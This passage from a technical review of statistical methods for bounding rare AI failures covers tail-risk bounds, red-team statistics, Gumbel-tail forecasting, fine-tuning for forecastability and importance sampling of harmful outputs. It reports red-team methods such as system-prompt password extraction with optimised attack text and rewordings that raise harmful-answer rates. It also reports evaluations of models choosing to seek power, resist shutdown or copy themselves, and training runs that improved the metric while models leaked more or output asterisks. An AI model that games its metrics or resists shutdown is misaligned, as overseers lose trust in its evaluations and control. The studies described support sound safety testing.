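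The assessor must also start with some confidence that the rate is much lower than the limit. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the rate is below the limit b, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the belief just below b and 10% just above it. Tests without failures can't distinguish two nearly equal rates, so confidence stays at 90% however many tests are run.

Engineers may be able to defend the belief that a short program practically never fails if they can prove its logic correct, but this belief is much harder to defend for a language model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that earlier versions of the method assumed tests without failures, as for nuclear protection systems, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. The paper extends the method to records that contain failures, though these support only a weaker claim.

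### From rates to severity

A tester who grades each outcome obtains a measured exceedance curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far it can be from the true one, whatever the shape of the distribution:

P(largest gap between the two curves ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = 0.043. If 2% of 1,000 episodes reach a given severity, then with 95% confidence the true share is between zero and 6.3%, and the same margin holds at every severity at once.

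The 99% ES depends only on the worst 1% of cases, which is less than the 4.3% margin. So even if all 1,000 tests had harmless results, the inequality can't rule out that every case in the worst 1% has the highest severity on the scale. Its only upper bound on the 99% ES is that highest severity.

This weakness comes partly from the inequality itself, which applies one margin to the whole curve, although a sample determines a share near zero much more precisely than a share near one half. By the rule of three, if 1,000 tests are all harmless, failures of any kind make up at most 0.3% of cases. At most 30% of the worst 1% of cases can then be failures, so the ES is at most 30% of the highest severity.

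| Harmless tests | Limit on 99% ES from DKW | Limit on 99% ES from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% of the highest severity | 30% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 14% | 0.03% |

Neither column is useful if the scale has no highest severity. Consider a system that is harmless except in one episode in a million, when it loses $1 billion. A thousand tests would miss this failure 99.9% of the time, yet it adds $1,000 to the mean loss per episode and $100,000 to the 99% ES. No finite sample can bound the mean or the ES without a cap on the loss or an assumption about the tail. Using extreme value theory to extrapolate from moderately severe failures to worse ones requires an assumption about the tail.

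VaR is easier to bound. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of cases are worse than the worst outcome in n independent tests. The worst outcome in 299 tests is therefore an upper bound on the 99% VaR at that confidence. This bound depends only on the order of outcomes, so it also works for ranked severities. The same bound at the one-in-a-million level takes about three million tests.

### Bounds for language models

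Several research groups have used such bounds in methods for making language models safer. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used them to choose the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. They tried 20 sets of instructions on 3,500 user queries and scored the toxicity of every reply from 0 to 1. They accepted only instructions for which the 92.5% VaR was below 0.05 with 95% confidence. The instructions that produced the most helpful replies failed this condition, and when they were used on queries held back for checking, the reply at the 92.5% level suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster.

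Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, tuned a filter instead. A scoring model rates each reply, and the system keeps generating replies until one scores below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the ES of human toxicity ratings would stay below a target with 95% confidence. They tested this on 10,000 prompts, using a second scoring model in place of human raters. All the bounds they used to set the threshold kept the ES below the target, but those based on the DKW inequality were so conservative that the system discarded many more replies than with the others.

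Their least cautious bound relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested it with 200 calibration examples on tasks such as finding tumours in images. It held in only about 84% of 1,000 repetitions, which they count as a failure. Older methods with exact guarantees held every time but greatly overestimated the risk. Shi and colleagues' own method, which also has an exact guarantee, kept the ES within its limit in at least 92% of repetitions and overestimated the risk much less.

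All these methods need a bounded severity score, a model that stays the same, and calibration examples drawn independently from the same distribution as real use. For filters of this type, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss. That holds for toxicity if a refusal counts as zero loss, but it would not hold for a medical chatbot whose refusal could harm someone who needs urgent advice.

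The experiments stop at the 90% or 92.5% level, which is a larger limitation for catastrophic risk. The worst tenth of a billion replies is 100 million, and a limit on their average toxicity gives almost no information about a failure that happens ten times a year.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Testers also want to know whether they have found every kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on Alan Turing's work breaking the German Enigma ciphers.

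This works because a draw that is set aside is new relative to the remaining draws only if none of them has the same type. The share of draws with a unique type therefore estimates how likely the next draw is to be of a type not yet seen. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought the method to software testing by treating kinds of program behaviour as species and test inputs as an ecologist's samples.

Most tests of an AI system reveal no failure, so the estimate must count only failure types, as the version in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) does. If 2,000 tests find 12 failure types exactly once each, the next test has about a 12/2,000 = 0.6% chance of revealing a new type. That chance falls as testers find more types, so another 2,000 tests would reveal at most about 12 new types on average.

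The estimate doesn't measure how severe a new type of failure would be. If a new type could have the highest severity on the scale, 0.6% of attempts could have that severity, and the 99% ES could be 60% of the highest severity even if every known failure were trivial.

The estimate's guaranteed precision is poor. For 2,000 draws at 95% confidence, the margin is 11 percentage points, according to a formula that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from McAllester and Ortiz. That margin covers the worst possible distribution, and the likely error with only 12 single sightings is a few tenths of a point. The estimate also fails when there are no single sightings, because it is then zero, while the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.15% after 2,000 attempts without a failure.

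The estimate also depends on how types are defined. If two of the 12 types are "leaks a password by e-mail" and "leaks a password by chat", an analyst who merges them has one type seen twice and only ten seen once, so the estimate drops to 0.5%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to text that language models generate, notes the opposite error, in which a method that sorts text by its wording treats paraphrases as separate types and so overestimates how much remains unseen.

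### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three, the distribution-free bounds and the Good–Turing estimate all assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. AI tests often break this assumption. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and has a model reword each one 30 times. If all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests give only as much information as 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate if none fail is 3%, not 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to systems whose chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. An assessor then needs evidence about the dependence as well as the failure rate.

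Test inputs must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability differs from one environment to another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability in one from its reliability in another. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests in a rare dialect, and one query in 10,000 is in that dialect. A billion queries will then produce about 10,000 failures. A test set in standard English will reveal none of them, even if it contains three billion prompts.

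Records of real use avoid this mismatch if they are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a driving monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. It finds that if the log shows only "four failures", an analyst can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Incident logs that omit severity probably have the same problem.

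Strictly, every update to an AI model resets the count of clean tests to zero, even if the update only repairs a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. The only direct evidence against this is another long run without failures. Salako and Muhammad cite conservative Bayesian methods that carry over some evidence from the old version, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. For AI models, that assumption would itself need testing, since retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault that prompted it.

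They also cite releasing a system in stages, where safe operation at each stage justifies a somewhat larger next one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior knowledge who wants a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage can extend total use by only about 5% in that stage. Use of AI products has grown much faster than that.

Users who adapt are a harder problem than updates, because they change the distribution in response to the system. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be so unusual that nobody would type it by chance in a billion queries, but once someone posts it online, thousands of people may use it the same day. Zollo and colleagues note that developers can hardly sample from a truly adversarial distribution in advance, since attacks they could easily anticipate would no longer be adversarial.

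*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that losses come from a fixed distribution. Its method tightens or loosens a control, such as a toxicity threshold, after every round of use. The paper proves that the ES of the losses that actually occur ends up close to the target or below it, even if an adversary chooses each round after seeing the current setting. The method still needs bounded losses and a severity score after every round.

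It also learns slowly about the far tail. With the constants in their proof and severities from 0 to 1, the guaranteed limit on 99% ES stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, for more than six million rounds. The limit on 90% ES drops to 1 after about 1,000 rounds. The control may settle much sooner in practice, but it reacts to losses after they happen, so it suits offensive replies better than failures that must never happen.

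### Why red-team finds give no rate

Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures rather than sampling from real use. They follow up on the inputs that nearly work and report the ones that succeed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a system that generates and refines its prompts during the search and measures unique vulnerabilities found per unit of time. This is a sensible measure of how productive the search is, but it has no fixed relation to the number of failures per query in real use.

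The mix of flaws found also depends on how the search is done. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies software flaws that AI systems helped find, and quotes Anthropic researchers who focused on memory corruption because such flaws are relatively easy to validate. If a large share of the flaws found are memory flaws, that is therefore only weak evidence that a large share of all flaws are. Automated searches can also settle on a few easy targets. *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for AI agents, measures the diversity of what it finds to detect this.

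Counting a red team's successes can give a misleading picture of how often each kind of failure will occur among ordinary users. Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts to extract private data and 500 to get help with a weapon, and succeeds 50 times at each. Among ordinary users, one query in 10,000 resembles the attempts to extract private data, and one in 100 million resembles the attempts to get help with a weapon. If those queries succeed as often as the red team's did, a billion queries will produce 10,000 leaks of private data and one case of weapons help.

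The calculation was possible only because the example gave the frequency of each kind of input in both the search and real use. Importance sampling depends on the same two quantities. An automated search can sometimes record how likely it was to generate each prompt, but a human expert cannot say how likely they were to think of a particular prompt. Reweighting also cannot account for failures on inputs that the search never tries.

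The Good–Turing estimate is just as vulnerable to how a red team chooses its tests. A team that follows up every success with variations will soon have seen each type of failure several times, which pushes the estimate towards zero even if whole areas remain unexplored. A team that avoids repeating itself sees each type only once, so its estimate equals its success rate. Neither estimate measures the chance that a user will meet a new kind of failure.

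Red-team results can be used to estimate a success rate if each team's whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose ten teams, chosen at random from a defined population of attackers and working separately with equal budgets, all fail to get a model to help with a weapon. The exact version of the rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of such teams that would succeed. Getting that bound below 1% would take 299 teams, all of them failing, and it would apply only to attackers with the same skills and budget, using the methods known at the time.

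## Experiments: forecasting the worst failures from small test sets

When a model refuses a dangerous request once, a pass-or-fail test doesn't show whether its chance of complying was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each test prompt, then use the highest values to forecast the chance for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

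After 1,000 pass-or-fail tests with no failures, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%. These forecasts can reach much lower rates, but only by assuming a particular shape for the tail. That tail describes how probable failures are, not how severe they are.

### How the forecast works

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every test prompt. If the behaviour is a fixed sentence, the tester can calculate p exactly from the probabilities that the model assigns to successive tokens. For a looser behaviour, the tester has to sample many replies to each prompt and count, and 100 replies will rarely reveal a p far below 1%.
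2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any score converts back to a valid probability.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 prompt.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least as high.
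5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. For a million prompts, read off the score that one prompt in a million should reach, and convert it back to p.

Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a p of 0.00001, and one in 1,000 reaches 0.001. The line through those two points gives the last three rows of this table:

| Rarity of prompt | p | −ln p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00001 | 11.51 | −2.44 |
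| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.016 | 4.14 | −1.42 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.083 | 2.49 | −0.91 |
| 1 in a million | 0.22 | 1.49 | −0.40 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.51 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by 0.6. The one-in-a-million prompt therefore has a p of about 0.22, although no prompt in the test was likely to cause a failure. A straight line in ln p would not have worked, because it would multiply p by 100 at every step and give an impossible value of 10 at the one-in-100,000 prompt.

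Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the share of draws above a high score x is roughly e<sup>−(x−μ)/β</sup>, where μ and β are constants, so its logarithm is a straight line in x. But the theory doesn't determine which of the three types applies to a given model. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with training. A language model's average error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, and searching through more prompts for the most effective one is a little like training for longer. Because this is only an intuition, the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

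They forecast three quantities. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the line in the example gives:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among all the prompts in the deployment. The forecast is 0.083.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, the forecast is one prompt in 32 million, so this deployment would probably contain none.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>). It averages about 58%.

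Aggregate risk can therefore be high even if no single prompt causes failures reliably enough to interest an attacker. Of the three metrics, aggregate risk is also the closest to an exceedance curve, because it depends on the number of failures. The line implies an average p of about nine in a million, so a million queries would produce about nine failures. About 87% of those failures would come from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 prompts contains only about one such prompt.

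### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned harmful instructions about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. They split these into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, all of which are now old.

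For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The log-normal method extrapolates from typical prompts, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten most dangerous. The table shows the mean log error, the average number of factors of ten between forecast and outcome.

| Behaviour and quantity | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
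|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fixed harmful sentence, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmful keyword, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misaligned answer, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answer, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

A log error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The forecasts of worst-query risk for harmful sentences were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If that share and the mean error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So most forecasts were usable but some were far off, and the method gives no error bars, so a developer can't tell which kind a given forecast is.

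The paper also reports that 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, but this figure covers only one setting, forecasting the risk at 90,000 prompts from 900 test prompts for the misuse behaviours. The mean log error for worst-query risk fell from about 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it gives developers false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk for harmful sentences in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. A method equally likely to err in either direction would underestimate it half the time.

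For the "misaligned answer" rows, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give an assistant its role, and then answered multiple-choice questions under them. In each question, one of the two options was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Many of the probabilities were already high, which made the very low error of 0.06 easier to achieve. For example, a forecast of 0.8 for an outcome of 0.9 has a log error of only 0.05. When no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability of the bad option above 0.5, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal.

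A fixed sentence is an artificial target, since a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the replies that contained a key term. The forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. These deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, because sampling replies takes much more compute than calculating the probability of a fixed sentence.

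The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. In 223 comparisons, the team could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and wanted the single most effective prompt. Following the forecast led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

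No deployment in these experiments was more than about 1,000 times larger than its test set. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, which is about twice as far on that plot as the largest increase they tested.

### The same forecast on real prompts

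Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for all eleven models. The actual worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with a median of 28 times across models. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

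These factors come from whichever deployment size gave each model its worst result, so they overstate the typical shortfall. They are also not much larger than the errors in the earlier experiments, where Jones and colleagues' forecasts from 100 test prompts were wrong by a factor of about 100 on average. The more important difference is the direction of the error, since those earlier forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time.

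### Three sources of error

To explain such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum split the gap between the forecast and actual highest scores into parts:

forecast − actual = rank noise + curvature − gap from a missing kind of input + remainder

The remainder is small when the tail is close to straight, but not when scores follow a Pareto distribution or have an upper limit.

#### Rank noise

The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies by chance. In 28% of test sets, the highest-scoring prompt is rarer than one in 3,000. In the example above, such a prompt would have a p of at least 0.0045. A line through that point and the one-in-100 point would give a forecast of 0.57 or higher for the p of the one-in-a-million prompt, when the true value is 0.22. In another 14% of test sets, the highest-scoring prompt is more common than one in 500, and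 the forecast would be 0.06 or lower.

Fitting the usual ten points reduces this effect but does not remove it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, apart from the scale of the tail, the noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten points, the noise also raises the forecast on average, because the top scores tend to be rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line rises too fast. The bias grows with the ratio of deployment size to test size. On a perfectly straight tail, a forecast for 90,000 prompts from 900 would on average be right for a deployment of about 410,000. By the same formula, a forecast for a billion prompts from 1,000 would be right for about 86 billion.

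Different assumptions about how rare the top scores are can remove the average bias, but most of the scatter remains. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the mean squared noise was 10.4 in the units of the proof. The best correction to the method reduced it to about 7, and no forecast that scales with the same ten scores can get below 5.1.

#### Curvature

The tail may change shape beyond the test data. In the example, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplied −ln p by 0.6, which gave a forecast of 0.22 for the one-in-a-million prompt. If the factor fell to 0.4 beyond the one-in-1,000 prompt, the actual p would be 0.64, and if it rose to 0.8, p would be 0.03. The two test results are consistent with either tail, so the forecast would be the same in both cases.

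A tester could try to detect a bend before trusting the line, but that takes a lot of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used toxicity ratings of single replies to estimate the tail's shape parameter, which is positive for heavy tails and near zero for thin ones. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the effect had vanished. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group, while the Gumbel-tail line uses ten.

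Even the values near 0.9, which would mean a very heavy tail, were misleading because these toxicity ratings can't exceed 1. When Zhou converted the ratings to log odds, which have no upper limit, the parameter fell to between −0.18 and 0 for all four models tested. This is close to the Gumbel type and gives some support to Jones and colleagues' choice, although it comes from a different scale and from ratings of replies rather than elicitation probabilities.

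#### A missing kind of input

The third source of error is the hardest to fix. Suppose one deployment prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten. The line in the example would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.083, but the actual risk would be 0.9.

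Fitting the line better would not help, because the scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about the trick. A tester can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell when unseen kinds of failure probably remain, but not to predict how often a new kind of prompt will succeed.

Safety training can also make the forecast less accurate. If it lowers p for ordinary prompts but leaves the trick as effective as before, test results improve and the forecast falls while the worst-query risk stays at 0.9, so the forecast underestimates that risk.

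### Why the two sets of results differ

The split could plausibly explain the disagreement. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a given substance from a single set of instructions to one model, so even a small sample probably includes every important kind. Rank noise would then make the forecasts too high more often than too low, as they were, because no missing kind would pull them down. This upward bias should also grow with deployment size, and the multiple-choice results fit this. With 100 test prompts, the share of forecasts that were too low fell from 27% for deployments of 10,000 to 17% for deployments of 90,000.

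Real users write about far more varied subjects, so 44 of their prompts are likely to miss some kinds of prompt altogether. But Schwarzer and Niekum did not measure each source of error separately for the eleven models, and curvature could also have made those forecasts too low.

Their other measurements make it hard to defend a simple contrast between real and artificial prompts. For four other scores from WildChat conversations, including the length and toxicity of replies, the average forecast for 50,000 conversations based on 5,000 test conversations was too high. One of the four was almost the same offensive-word score as in the test of eleven models. For deployments ten times the size of the test set, its average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these scores level off near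 an upper limit that the test set doesn't reach, but their further checks did not confirm this.

A developer therefore can't assume the forecast errs on the safe side, or correct it with a fixed safety margin taken from another dataset. Holding back part of the data and forecasting it is a useful check, but it only tests forecasts up to the size of the part held back. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from such a check, but for a deployment little more than twice the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive, which would gradually bring in the missing kinds and help when users change their behaviour.

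### Training a model to be forecastable

If no forecaster can predict the effect of inputs it has never seen, another option is to change the model so that it responds to rare inputs as it does to common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large mock deployment, and fit the line to the test set. They then adjust the model to shrink the squared gap between the line and the highest deployment scores.

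A model could also close that gap by failing more often on ordinary prompts, which would raise the line. To discourage this, the training ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score. A separate penalty discourages changes to the model's other behaviour.

The main test was a game in which the system prompt contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password. About 0.3% contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not used in training, fine-tuning cut the mean squared error from 3.08 to 0.07, which means the typical error fell from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of less than 2.

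Training the model directly to keep the password secret and applying a statistical correction to the original forecast each cut the squared error less than sixfold. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. That figure comes from the model's calculated probabilities because sampling replies could not confirm it.

The advantage was less clear in a second test, in which a small agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Fine-tuning for forecastability reduced the squared error 14-fold, but training the agent to perform better reduced it 15-fold. After a statistical correction to both, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively. The forecastable agent's worst performance also improved more than the other agent's.

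The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. In the first run with 8 billion, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4, partly because the model leaked the password so often that failures were no longer rare. With a stricter system prompt and new attacks, the average improvement was at least 131-fold at all four sizes tested, although individual runs varied enormously.

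On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training gave much smaller gains. For the smallest Qwen3 model, it cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, using 250 test prompts and a line through the top 50 scores. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts, and the probability of an offensive opening on the riskiest prompt fell about 50-fold on average. This result is the most relevant to real use, because the password game was guaranteed to include a rare kind of input that training could learn to suppress.

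### What can go wrong when the measure becomes the target

Training a model against a safety measure can improve the measure without making the model safer, as happened twice in these experiments. In an early version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum left out the rule against raising scores. Training cut the forecast's squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but it also raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

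In Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on toxic prompts, the forecast improved at all four model sizes, and the calculated risk fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. But the models they sampled had stopped giving usable answers, and most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to prevent this checked the first token the model generated, which opened its private reasoning, instead of the first token of its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

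The password score has a similar limitation because it covers only the first token of the reply. A model could score well and still leak the password a few words later. To check for this, they sampled longer replies from both the original and the fine-tuned version of a 4-billion-parameter model, 8,064 from each. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The fine-tuned version never leaked it. By the rule of three, its leak rate on those prompts is below about 0.04%, though this bound should be somewhat higher because each prompt received several replies.

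The method also needs examples of the rare inputs it is meant to make predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only kinds of input that the training had included. In the password game, for example, the training data contained the same kind of optimised attack as the final test, with different passwords. The researchers expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small test sets. A developer who has a large collection of rare attacks can use those attacks to make later forecasts more accurate. Neither the original forecast nor the fine-tuned model offers any guarantee about attacks that nobody has collected.

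## Experiments: estimating rare failures by directed sampling

Forecasts of the worst prompt require elicitation probabilities that are often too small to measure by sampling a few hundred answers. Directed sampling can measure them by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that increase. This works only if the sampler produces every important kind of failure and the judge mislabels few enough answers.

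### Importance sampling

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.99% of the time. It gives harmful answer A in 0.002% of cases and harmful answer B in 0.008%, so its probability of failure is one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain no failures.

Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts in proportion to its probability under the original model, p, divided by its probability under the proposal, q:

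estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x<sub>i</sub>) × p(x<sub>i</sub>)/q(x<sub>i</sub>)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose an altered copy of the model refuses only half the time, gives answer A 10% of the time and gives answer B 40% of the time. Each A has a weight of 0.00002/0.1, or 0.0002, and each B has a weight of 0.00008/0.4, also 0.0002. A thousand answers from the copy contain about 500 failures, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need ten million answers to be as precise.

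A tester with access to both models can calculate every weight exactly by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to successive tokens. The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every failure the original can, but how much it varies from run to run depends on the proposal. To build the ideal proposal, the tester would already need to know the probability of failure.

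### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use an altered, less safe copy of a model as the proposal. They first show why one answer per query is too few. They gave five small open models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a standard set of requests that a model should refuse, and used no tricks to get around the safeguards. For each query, they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and then 10,000 random ones.

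| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed the ranking. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples it gave them to more queries. Neither column of the table measures how often a model fails. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on every query would score about 63% in the last column. A model that failed half the time on 2% of queries and never on the rest would score only 2%, but would produce 100 times as many failures.

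To measure the probabilities themselves, Angell and colleagues sampled from the altered copy. A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often, but it also makes the answers less like the original model's, so the weights vary more. They therefore ran a preliminary round on a tenth of the queries and chose the settings expected to give the least variable estimates.

With 1,000 samples per query, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. In another test, on leading but harmless questions, the method reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, which was rare, than for invented facts, which were more common.

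These checks do not test estimates far into the tail. At a failure probability of one in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, and a single failure is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out every query for which direct sampling found no failure. Nothing confirms the smallest published estimates, which go down to five in a trillion.

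The probabilities were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling supports the general pattern. On a subset of 100 queries, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings.

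A developer therefore needs estimates for many wordings, and can use them to forecast the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries whose probability of failure is at most τ, then:

P(at least one of n new queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>

For example, if one tested query in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, the chance that at least one of 500 new queries does is 39%. Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, this formula assumes no shape for the tail. But it gives a zero chance that any new query will have a higher failure probability than the highest in the test set.

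Angell and colleagues made reliable forecasts, but they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every original query had rewordings on both sides of the split. The "unseen" queries were therefore new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to forecast than new requests.

### Rare words and estimates of zero

Research on this problem began with a narrower question, which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a very small model would pick one particular token next when the prompt was a random string of tokens from a known distribution. The model always picked its most probable token, so all the randomness came from the prompt. The setup was artificial, but it allowed unusually thorough checks, because they could run more than four billion prompts from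 each of eight distributions and count how often the model picked that token.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested Wu and Hilton's methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The importance samplers search for prompts that trigger the chosen token. For the rarest tokens they often found none, so the estimate was exactly zero.

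Another of the original methods avoids estimates of zero by working with the model's internal states. It divides each state into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so 1,000 prompts give a million combinations. Recombining is valid only if the two parts vary independently. In the retest, the method overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

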